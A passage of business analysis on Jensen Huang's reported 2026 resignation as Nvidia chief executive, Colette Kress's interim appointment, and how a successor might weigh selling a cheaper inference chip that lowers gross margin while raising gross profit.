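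Huang held only about 3.6% of Nvidia when he left, according to *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026), so he had to keep the board's support. His standing as founder probably gave him more time than a hired manager would have had. But founders are not always necessary. Amazon kept paying for Trainium after Jeff Bezos stepped down as chief executive in 2021, and the chip became competitive years later.

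Huang resigned as chief executive and director on 12 November 2026 after press reports about his personal relationships, not over a disagreement about strategy. The board appointed Colette Kress, chief financial officer since 2013, as interim chief executive. NVIDIA said it would consider internal and external candidates for the permanent job and expected no interruption to its product plans.

His departure should matter little when Nvidia's best customers want a rival's product, as they did with fast decode, because any competent successor would see the profit in responding. Deciding whether to sell a cheap inference chip would be harder. Suppose Nvidia sells $450 billion of its usual products at a gross margin of 72%, then adds $50 billion of cheap chips at 50%. Its gross profit rises from $324 billion to $349 billion, but its gross margin falls to just under 70%.

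That would be below the 72–73% that Huang targeted for the next fiscal year. Investors who judge Nvidia by its margin might object even though it was earning more money. Huang could have answered them by pointing to CUDA, which also lowered margins before it paid off. Kress has worked at Nvidia for 13 years, but neither she nor an outside successor could claim to have made that decision.
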